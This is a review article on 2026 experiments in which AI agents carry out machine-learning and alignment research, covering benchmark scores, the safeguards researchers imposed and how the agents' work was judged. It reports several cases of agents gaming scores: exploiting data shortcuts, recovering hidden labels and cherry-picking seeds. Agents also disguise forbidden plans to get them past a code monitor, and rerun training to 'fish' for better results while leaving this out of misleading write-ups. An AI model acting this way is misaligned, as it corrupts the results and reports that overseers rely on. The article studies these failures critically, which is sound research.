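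Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the central idea of the withheld method. It usually understood the idea but still scored below the baseline. In one case, its program for generating extra training data never produced any, and the agent trained without it. For these models, implementing an idea was therefore at least as much of an obstacle as coming up with one.

### Inventing a method instead of tuning one

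An agent can beat a baseline through better tuning alone, as the inventors of many optimisers unknowingly did with AdamW. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to rule this out. In each of its 140 tasks, the agent can edit only one component, such as the optimiser or a type of layer. The evaluation harness, batch size and training length are fixed, and the number of weights is capped. Without the cap, some agents beat the best human method by making the model bigger.

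Every submission runs in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. On each metric, the worst human baseline scores 0 and the best scores 50. The task score is the geometric mean of the scores across the settings, so a method that scores 0 in one setting scores 0 overall. Agents see the full code of the baselines and can test their work up to three times.

Opus 4.6 scored 28.1 on its first attempt and 36.0 on its final one. The best human baselines scored 42.6 (less than 50 because different methods win in different settings). The results varied widely between fields. Opus 4.6 beat the human baselines 50.1 to 41.3 in optimisation and theory, and 45.6 to 41.7 in robotics. In trustworthy learning, which covers topics such as privacy and resistance to attacks, it lost 27.6 to 45.6.

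Lyu and colleagues conclude that agents are better at tuning than at invention. Their evidence comes mainly from weaker models, which scored higher when the instructions asked for engineering improvements instead of a new method. Changing the instructions made little difference to the scores of Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Experts who read the submissions found that most of them recombined parts of the baselines and presented the result as new. In ResearchGym, more than 20 runs on one problem all produced versions of the same approach under different names. This is a weakness if a company hopes to get many different ideas by running many agents. But recombination can work, since SwiGLU combined two known parts and became standard.

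### Whether gains survive a hidden test

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents' gains hold up on held-out data. It compared six agents on 18 research tasks, all with the same language model, the same code editor and 100 experiments per run. The agents saw only validation scores, and the framework ran the held-out test once, on the version with the best validation score. The average improvement on that test was between 0.13 and 0.19, where 1 would be the full range of the metric. Validation and test gains differed by 0.02 to 0.05 on average, so most of the validation gain carried over to the test.

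The scores are still slightly too high, because a result below the baseline counted as zero. Under this rule, a change that has no effect, and whose test score is equally likely to be 0.02 above or below the baseline, would average +0.01.

The simplest agent did almost as well as the most complex. Autoresearch, which keeps a change only if it improves the validation score, averaged 0.192. The AI Scientist v2, which explores a branching tree of solutions in four stages, averaged 0.193. Autoresearch did best on tasks where many small changes help, and got stuck where few do. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts like Autoresearch and explores several branches when progress stops, which reached 0.208. They tested it on the same 18 tasks that inspired it, so its lead may shrink on new ones. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that another agent scores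 above the original six, but that the gaps between the leaders are small compared with the variation between seeds.

In MLS-Bench, more intensive search gave worse results on a hidden setting. In the ordinary version, with three tests per task, the strong models' gains carried over to a setting unlike the others. Lyu and colleagues then used two heavier methods, one that evolves a population of programs and one that keeps training the language model on its own results. Both methods were given two of the three settings. Scores on those two held steady or rose, while scores on the hidden one fell. The long search in MLS-Bench did a lot of harm compared with the little done by a hundred experiments in FML-bench, probably because two settings are far too few to guide a search of that size.

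### What a fixed budget and metric leave out

In most of these experiments, the experimenter has already decided how large a model to test on, a decision the researcher with the new activation function had to make herself. Lyu and colleagues let the agents decide on five tasks about training language models. Each agent had previously been given three runs at a fixed size of 345 million weights. Now it could divide the compute of two such runs however it liked among up to 20 tests, with models as small as 51 million weights. Only one of the five agents, GPT-5.4, did better than before. Opus 4.6 used its compute aggressively, and its score fell.

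Tests with short budgets also don't show how agents handle long projects. In PostTrainBench, Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, and many agents quit well before the limit. In ResearchGym, progress levelled off after about nine hours, and giving the best runs another 12 hours and $10 brought no further gain. One ResearchGym agent started a training run that crashed, then checked the log at least six times over the next eight hours. It noted that the file had not changed since 12:57, concluded that the output was probably delayed, and kept waiting. Later models work reliably for longer than these 2025 models, but a win in a ten-hour test is still weak evidence of how an agent would handle a month-long project.

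A tight budget can keep agents from trying the best solution. One of the ResearchGym papers improved how a language model splits up the vocabulary of materials science by training a model on a new dataset built from thousands of documents. The agents always wrote text-matching rules instead, which are quick to code and score, and none of them beat the baseline.

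## Experiments with agents that develop alignment training methods

Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Much of this research has no agreed way to score results, but in 2026 two Anthropic studies turned parts of it into tasks with fixed scores and gave teams of Claude agents days instead of hours to work on them. In the April study, the agents reached a nearly perfect score but also found several ways to cheat, and only some of their ideas worked in other settings. The August study used stricter scoring, and its agents' methods held up much better in further tests.

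### A weak teacher for a strong student

People can still judge most of what a language model writes. If models become much more capable than their trainers, the trainers will sometimes reward answers that look right but are wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied this problem with two existing models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). A small model labels the training data in place of the human trainer, making some mistakes. A larger model, the student, then trains on those labels. Ideally, the student is already capable enough to learn the task without copying the mistakes.

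The metric is performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the task is to pick the better of two chatbot answers, the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 65% of the time has recovered 5 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.25. At 79%, its PGR would be 0.95. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out that a student that imitates its teacher perfectly, including its mistakes, scores 0.

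In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Jiaxin Wen (not the Wen of the optimiser study), Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to agents. The teacher model had half a billion weights and the student four billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. For a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23.

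Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, for a total of 800 agent-hours. They shared findings and code, and submitted predictions to a server that held the correct labels and returned the PGR. They reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison was unfair to the two researchers, who had 14 working days between them and only tuned existing methods, while the agents had far more time and could also invent new ones. The agents' result of 0.97 is probably also too high, because they could submit as often as they liked and build on whatever scored best. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set.

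Many of the agents' ideas were simple. One method, with a PGR of 0.68, trains the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on all of them with a lower learning rate. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, compares the teacher's labels with the student's predictions, estimates how likely each label is to be wrong, and trains the student on corrected labels. Wen and colleagues could understand and check such methods much faster than they could have come up with them.

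The agents did best when each was given a different, loosely described direction to start from, such as reweighting the data. Without these directions, they soon converged on a few approaches and ended with a lower PGR. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that this lower PGR was still almost triple the human result. Prescribing a fixed workflow also made the agents less effective in development runs, because it stopped them from trying a quick experiment before committing to a full one.

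### Raising the score without solving the problem

Wen and colleagues had tried to remove patterns from their data that would give away the answers. The agents still found several illegitimate ways to raise their scores:

- Shortcuts in the data. In the mathematics dataset, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the teacher and pick that answer. In the programming dataset, an agent grouped solutions by which language model had probably written them, then worked out which groups were more often right.
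- Running the code. Some agents wrote tests for the programs they were supposed to judge and read off the correct labels.
- Choosing lucky seeds. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many seeds, kept the model with the best test score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process.
- Recovering hidden labels. Agents inferred some of the correct answers from how the server's score changed between submissions. They did this for the few examples about which they were least certain.

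Running tests defeated the purpose of this experiment, which was meant to represent situations where nobody has a reliable check, although it is normally a good way to judge a program.

Limiting submissions suppressed these tricks only when agents had about ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work. At any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks. A limit also leaves any shortcut in the data, and an agent can look for one without submitting anything. The team hadn't predicted the tricks, and when it patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

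Methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and programming data also scored well on separate test sets of harder or differently sourced examples. These sets were meant to catch such shortcuts but presumably contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main search on the chat data, which was the hardest to exploit. Anthropic adds that the team detected and disqualified the hacked entries.

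### How well the April ideas transferred

Wen and colleagues next applied two of the ideas from the chat task to mathematics and programming, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. The best idea reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, where the best human-tuned method reached about half that. These results are better evidence for the idea than its 0.97 on the chat task, because the agents had not developed it on these datasets.

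The second idea reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at judging programs. It relied heavily on the student's judgments from before training, which were much less accurate for programs than for mathematics.

Wen and colleagues applied one idea to Claude Sonnet 4 in a production-scale trial, using Anthropic's training infrastructure and data. The 0.5-point gain was within the noise. They suspect they didn't draw out the model's existing knowledge well enough, since they only asked it for a one-token choice between two answers.

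Anthropic's summary describes the method in this trial as the agents' "most effective", but the research report identifies it as the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78. The method that reached 0.97 apparently never had a production trial. The result still shows that a large gain on a small model can vanish in a commercial one, but not how often this happens.

### Stricter scoring for ten alignment failures

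*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measure. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of an open model with 2 to 7 billion weights. Other agents first wrote a survey of published methods. Each attempt was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and each search lasted up to 48 hours.

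The score combined three to five benchmarks. On each one, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the new model had closed:

gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

It then combined the results with a geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of *n* results), as in MLS-Bench. These invented results show how much one neglected benchmark lowers the score.

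| Gap closed on three benchmarks | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 90%, 90%, 1% | 60% | 20% |
| 90%, 90%, 0% | 60% | 0% |

Chen and colleagues also added several safeguards:

- Model submission. Agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. They therefore couldn't label the questions by a shortcut or recover the answers one by one.
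- Capability check. The evaluator tested every model on general knowledge, school arithmetic and instruction-following. It disqualified a model if its 95% confidence interval on any of these lay entirely below the original model's.
- Hidden benchmark. For each failure, the researchers kept back a benchmark that tested the same kind of misbehaviour in new situations or a new format. The operating system blocked the agents from reading it.
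- Frozen method paper. Before training, the agent had to write a short paper on its method, its data and its reasons. The system froze the text before any results existed, so the agent couldn't make up a rationale afterwards.
- Code monitor. A copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or learned from a more capable model. Another monitor rejected code that didn't match the method paper. After any edit, the agent needed a new approval.

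### Results on the ten failures

The table shows how much of the gap each search closed and, for the seven failures that human researchers worked on, how much their best idea closed. The human results include some ideas that failed the capability check.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Agents | Best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 0% |
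| Deception | Contradicts its own beliefs under pressure | 82% | 68% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or tool output | 79% | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | – |
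| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 23% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | – |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 12% |

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues selected the leading method with the best hidden score for further tests. Its gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though the largest had only 14 billion weights.

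Another test used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke misbehaviour and a judge model rates the worst response from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the originals on almost every type of failure and conversation length. This is the most independent of the tests, because nobody had used audit scores to choose these methods.

Higher scores on the benchmarks didn't always mean much safer behaviour. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from across the ranking. On deception, the original model's rating was 7.5, a mid-ranked method lowered it to 5.4, and the top-ranked method lowered it to 5.7. On prompt injection, the corresponding ratings were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Nearly all of the audited improvement was already present in the mid-ranked methods. The further benchmark gains may have been specific to the benchmarks, or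 real but too small for 100 audits per method to detect.

The capability check was also fairly weak. With 200 to 300 questions per test, it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following got worse in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but a drop in all ten models suggests that the methods do impair instruction-following, even though some of the runs shared an original model. A revised version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describes the methods as "largely preserving" general capability.

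### Optimising a single benchmark

To test whether the range of benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues had a team optimise for just one of the prompt-injection benchmarks. The team's winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the team had not optimised for, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other.

They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team optimising for a different benchmark. All three teams made progress on their own benchmark. On the tests they hadn't optimised for, their winners' average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

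A model can also score well on a single jailbreak benchmark by refusing everything. On two of the three benchmarks, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed far more of the gap than methods that passed it (for example, 95% compared with 43%). Some of the resulting models answered only 6% of harmless requests.

Using many benchmarks didn't remove this temptation. In a separate week-long search, agents tried to fix ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion weights, using Petri ratings as the metric. The best submission that passed every check scored 21.6. The highest-scoring submission reached 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests, so without the refusal check the search would have selected a much less useful model.

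### The comparison with human researchers

The human ideas came from 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety and a paper on one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and knew which benchmarks would be used to evaluate it. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and trained models with each one using three seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after a team of five agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours.

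However, the researchers never saw any results, so they couldn't improve their proposals. This is a severe handicap under a geometric mean, because an idea that helps on all but one benchmark can still score zero. A researcher who saw that result might have fixed the idea within hours.

The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. A typical benchmark in the study had about 200 questions. If a model gets half of them right, the gap closed varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 7 points on one benchmark, or 4 points on an average of three. The luckiest of 150 equally good methods would then look roughly 11 points better than it was. That could explain most of the agents' lead on deception, but not their leads of more than 50 points on jailbreaks and prompt injection.

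A second experiment suggests that the agents' advantage came mostly from being able to iterate. Chen and colleagues started 30 new searches from human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups ended with similar scores, so the human ideas were no worse as starting points, at least when agents could test and revise them. Nobody has measured what a human researcher would achieve with 150 attempts.

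The agents mostly refined published methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from the literature. On deception, the best human idea and the winning agent method both centered on training the model to give the same answer with and without pressure. The agent added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so the model couldn't succeed by contradicting everything.

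The agents were good value even without new ideas. At the study's rate of about $4 per agent-hour for model use, running five agents for 48 hours cost $960, excluding GPUs, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

### Cheating under the stricter rules

The agents still tried to cheat, but less successfully. After the searches, a monitor read the agents' full records, including their reasoning, and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one flagged method reached the top three in its search, and none became a reported result.

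The true number could be higher, since these are only the attempts the monitor caught. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention such plans in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to evade detection, and that a model more intent on a high score might try harder.

### A trial on a commercial model

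Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could help align a stronger one. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

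The August result was much better than the 0.5 points in April, but it didn't test transfer, because the agent searched on the large model itself. In April, the team had moved an idea from a small model to a large one. The agent had also optimised the Petri score that Chen and colleagues then reported, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with many problems besides these ten. The trial shows that agents can quickly improve a measured score on a commercial-scale model, but not that 2,400 examples can replace the full alignment training.

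### Possible reasons for the better transfer

Several changes between the studies could have made the August methods transfer better.

| Change in August | Why it could help | Evidence that it improves transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Several benchmarks, combined by a geometric mean | A method can't win by exploiting one benchmark | Methods from single-benchmark searches did not generalise, for two failures |
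| Agents submit a model and never see test questions | Shortcuts and label recovery become much harder | No separate test |
| Code monitor and frozen method paper | Agents can't openly train on benchmark data or justify a result afterwards | No separate test |
| Hidden benchmark helps choose the final method | The choice favours methods that generalise | No separate test, but the top-scoring methods passed the hidden benchmark without this choice |
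| Survey of published methods | Agents start from techniques that have worked before | Raised the search score in one pair of runs; nobody tested transfer |
| Newer Claude model | Agents may design better methods | No separate test |

The range of benchmarks has the best support. The single-benchmark searches suggest that rules against cheating aren't enough, because a method can follow every rule and still learn only one benchmark's peculiarities. But no experiment used many benchmarks without a monitor, and none isolated the effect of every change.

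The August tests may also have been easier to pass. In April, an idea developed for judging chatbot answers had to work for judging mathematics and programs, and then on a commercial model. In August, a method usually had to reduce the same misbehaviour on a different benchmark or in a somewhat larger model. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark consisted of unseen games from a benchmark the agents had already optimised for. To find out how much the scoring rules helped, researchers would have to rerun the April problem under the August rules, adding one safeguard at a time, and test the winning ideas on the same new tasks.

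## Experiments with agents on open research questions

The agents in both alignment studies worked towards a score that researchers had designed. On an open research question, an agent also has to choose the hypothesis and the evidence. In several experiments from the second half of 2026, agents handled the engineering for such questions but didn't produce research that experts valued. Some also wrote reports that made a failed project look successful.

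### Finding a new training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that its language model has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first version, in which the method to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs. In SDPO, a model acts as its own teacher and learns from its earlier mistakes.

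GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing method, which they were given as the baseline. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The outcome depended on a score, as on a fixed-score task, but the agents had to come up with the idea themselves, implement it, interpret their experiments and decide when to stop.

Owen and Bye express the result as a share of SDPO's gain over the baseline. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35%, but it also made training much slower. In a hypothetical example, the baseline scores 60 and SDPO scores 70 after ten hours of training. A slower method that scores 63.5 after fifteen hours achieves 35% of the gain, but if it scored only 61.5 after ten hours, its share at equal time is 15%. The comparison at equal time is fairer because a developer could also spend five extra hours training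 with SDPO or the baseline.

Sol's real share likewise fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar training times and counted only gains within the scope of the task. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

Both agents nevertheless reported scores that overstated how well their methods worked. When their ideas failed, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that they would get a high score by chance. The transcripts show that both agents recognised the problem and went ahead. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model from different points in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, while Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye think this was probably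 reward hacking, but they can't tell how much was intentional cheating rather than confusion.

The write-ups were also misleading in what they emphasized. Both described their mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms had little effect, and barely acknowledged existing work, even where the agent's reasoning showed that it had started from that work. A reader could come away believing the method was new and useful even if every statement was true. Epoch AI's researchers had to check every result themselves, and such checking can cancel out much of the time an agent saves.

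### When the agent already knows the answer

Newer models came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, and Owen and Bye ran them too, although the models' training data probably included the SDPO paper. These runs can show whether a model can carry out a good idea once it has one, but not whether it can come up with the idea itself.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model, using a method it derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account, though it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments, and then presented a change that contributed little to its score as its main novelty. In a separate run, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

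Execution was therefore still an obstacle, as in ResearchGym, which makes the main result harder to interpret. If a model can't reproduce SDPO even when given the paper, its failure to find something comparable unaided doesn't show that it lacked ideas. It might have had a good idea and dropped it after a faulty test, much as Fable 5.1 did with SDPO.

The standard was also high, because SDPO is a published success and many human research projects produce nothing as good. Epoch AI compared the agents' work with the finished paper, not with the work of a human team that had the same baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours. Fable 5's result may also understate what Anthropic's best models can do, because Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research, according to Kirgis and colleagues.

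### Questions from unpublished papers

Epoch AI could score its agents automatically because the question was how to train a better model. Answers to many research questions can't be scored automatically, so Kirgis and colleagues relied on graders who had already spent months on the same question. In their "shadow evaluation", researchers with an unpublished paper write down its central question without hinting at a promising approach. An agent tries to answer it, and the same researchers grade the resulting paper as if they were reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training, because nobody has published it.

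The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One is about whether a language model's persona can be broken down into traits, such as cheerfulness, that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's weights. The other is about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The problem is to build a detector that raises an alarm when new data make the model less accurate, but not when the data have changed harmlessly.

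Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each had $3,000 for model use, additional GPU credit, its own computer and full web access. The agents originally had five days, but both submitted drafts that their own AI reviewer had rated a "Weak Reject", so the team gave them a sixth.

| Criterion | Persona paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
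| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

In the persona project, the agent picked five traits by hand and measured them mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. But it had also trained the models on text typical of those traits, so a model could score higher just by picking up some of the vocabulary. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, called the measure "weak and potentially circular". This is another case of a flawed metric, but here the agent chose the metric itself.

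In the TabPFN project, the agent considered and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model offer no advantage for detecting harmful changes. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt must fail. The agent also proposed a detector that uses only the model's predictions, but Nguyen found the detector nearly identical to published methods. It scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

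The reviewers also praised parts of the agents' work. The agents surveyed the literature well, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. They ran hundreds of GPU-hours of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem without help. In a survey beforehand, 9 of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The persona agent also found that training a model on the style of misaligned answers, without the harmful content, didn't make it misbehave more widely. Africa considered this finding significant, but only because it was unexpected.

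Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking either. The agents started with attractive claims and abandoned them when the evidence contradicted them. Five times, a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts for part of the work) invented or misrepresented a result, and the main agent caught it each time. The difference from InnovationEval may come from the goal. Epoch AI's agents had to beat a target score and could raise their own score with reruns, while these agents had to satisfy a reviewer and seem to have thought an honest negative result would be enough.

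### Why the agents failed

Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours reading the logs and identified five recurring failures:

- Poor judgement of what good research requires. The persona agent planned about 42 hours of exploration, saw some basic positive results from its first method, and settled on it after five hours.
- Little creativity once a plan ran into trouble. When reviews exposed a weakness, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing a stronger test.
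- No return to the beginning. They reran experiments and made small changes of direction, but never dropped the whole approach and started again.
- A poor sense of time and money. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again.
- Instruction drift. The agents acknowledged rules early on and later ignored them. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

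Agents may leave their budgets unspent because language models learn from text written by people, for whom a week is a short time to write a paper. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but it doesn't seem to plan accordingly. GPT-5.5 also stopped early on PostTrainBench and had to be prompted by hand each time to continue.

The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and in fifteen rounds of revision the agents' own reviewer never accepted a paper. But it listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The agents also put too much trust in the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient of the outside tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) likewise concludes that nobody should rely on this tool alone.

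Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in using AI reviewers' verdicts as training rewards, because the agents' own reviewer correctly rejected both papers. However, a reviewer that rejected every paper would have done the same, so the reviewer would need to be tested on good papers as well as bad ones.

### A second model and a different scaffold

A poor scaffold can make a model look less capable than it is. A bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and 5 in the persona run, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. The team had earlier asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold using logs from pilot runs, but it made broad changes based on single examples, and the basic problems remained.

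Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent had the opposite budget problem. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly by moving from one hypothesis to the next, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. It did find a real dataset that had shifted over time or between groups, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But its experiments were again too small to support much, and it ended with another negative finding and no new contribution.

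Given the repeat, a fault in OpenClaw is unlikely to explain the whole result, but a better scaffold might still help. In the survey before the experiment, 11 of 12 colleagues thought a stronger scaffold would or might fix a failure.

### Two papers and graders who knew

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. The median forecast in the survey was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept. If that were right, both papers would fail 49% of the time. The reviews and logs are better evidence than the number of rejections, because they show the same mistakes in different projects and with different models.

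The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. This shows slightly in Africa's notes, where he wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", a side comment he wouldn't have put in a real review. Still, most of the objections don't depend on taste. A circular measure, for example, is a fault regardless of the grader's preferences. Nguyen agreed with the TabPFN agent that the signals it had tried don't work, but rejected its generalization to all other signals.

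Some members of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have influenced which questions the team chose and how it interpreted the logs. The team published the reviews and the forecasts. In their essay on the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say they would like people who disagree with them to join the core team for future evaluations.

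A larger gap is the lack of a comparison with a capable researcher who was new to the topic and had the same six days. The researchers who wrote the two papers had months, and they judged the agents' computing budget sufficient for a single question. A newcomer might also have produced a rejected paper, but probably would not have left half the money unspent, as the agents did.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect quick gains wherever a program can check the result, such as in making models cheaper to run, but they doubt that such gains add up to an explosion in AI progress. They also concede that nobody knows whether progress depends on the open-ended work that agents fail at. If companies can get most of their progress from tasks with a score, these failures will matter much less.

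### Acceptance by peer review

Another way to judge an agent's paper is to submit it to a conference whose reviewers don't know who wrote it. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known system tested this way, the AI Scientist, which generates research ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments, analyses the data and writes the paper. Its second version produced three papers for blind review at a 2025 workshop of ICLR, another leading AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. In the same year, Zochi, a system from the company Intology, had a paper accepted at the main ACL conference on language technology, a higher bar than a workshop, though people helped to prepare the manuscript and reply to reviewers.

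Blind review removes one weakness of the shadow evaluations, since reviewers who don't know that an AI wrote a paper can't mark it down for that. But an acceptance shows only that a few reviewers found the paper good enough for that venue, not that its results are right. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line. A reviewer with a few hours would have had little chance of noticing that Fable 5 had rerun its training in search of a better score, because the evidence was in the transcripts.

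An accepted paper is also weak evidence that a system is reliable unless the developers report every attempt, because papers are cheap to generate and developers can submit many. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits twenty has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. The AI Scientist's record is more informative because the number of submissions is public. But only one of its three submissions was accepted, so the 95% confidence interval for its true acceptance rate runs from about 1% to 91%, and the count leaves out any drafts that the developers chose not to submit.

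Chance also plays a large part in whether a paper is accepted. In the NeurIPS experiments with two committees, about half of the variation in review scores was subjective. A system whose papers are slightly below the standard will therefore get some of them accepted, and its developer can cite only those. Selecting lucky scores inflates the results of an architecture search in the same way, except that the luck there comes from random seeds instead of reviewers.

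Agents' papers could therefore do well in blind review and badly in shadow evaluations without contradiction. The venues, the models and the time graders can spend all differ. A fairer comparison would have the same experts grade an agent's paper and a human's paper on the same question, without knowing which was which.

### Everyday research work

Epoch AI also tested models on work its own staff do. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that ordinary benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for those tests. Epoch AI instead chose tasks that require a model to gather context and use tools, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short research articles, and applied the standards it expects of people. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the October version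 of the test covered 11 tasks and six models. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting an average of 65% of the grading criteria.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

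A model can have a high average score without a single complete success, because one serious fault may spoil a piece of work. Suppose a report must meet ten criteria and a model meets each one 82% of the time. If the failures are independent, only 14% of its reports will meet all ten. A manager would have to read every report to find the good ones.

On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. These weaknesses resemble those in the shadow evaluations, although the tasks were much smaller and the models were newer. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so they couldn't have replaced Epoch AI's human graders.

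The two leading models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of standard benchmarks but differed by 17 points on this test. That is a good argument for such tests, but this one is small and reflects one organisation's standards. Epoch AI was also judging possible replacements for its own staff. Most of its work is research about AI, so the scores are only indirect evidence about building AI systems.

### Newer models and the choice of experiments

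*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that agents are improving at research judgement. To separate the choice of experiments from the coding, the model under test designs each experiment and interprets the result, while a fixed coding agent runs the experiments. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

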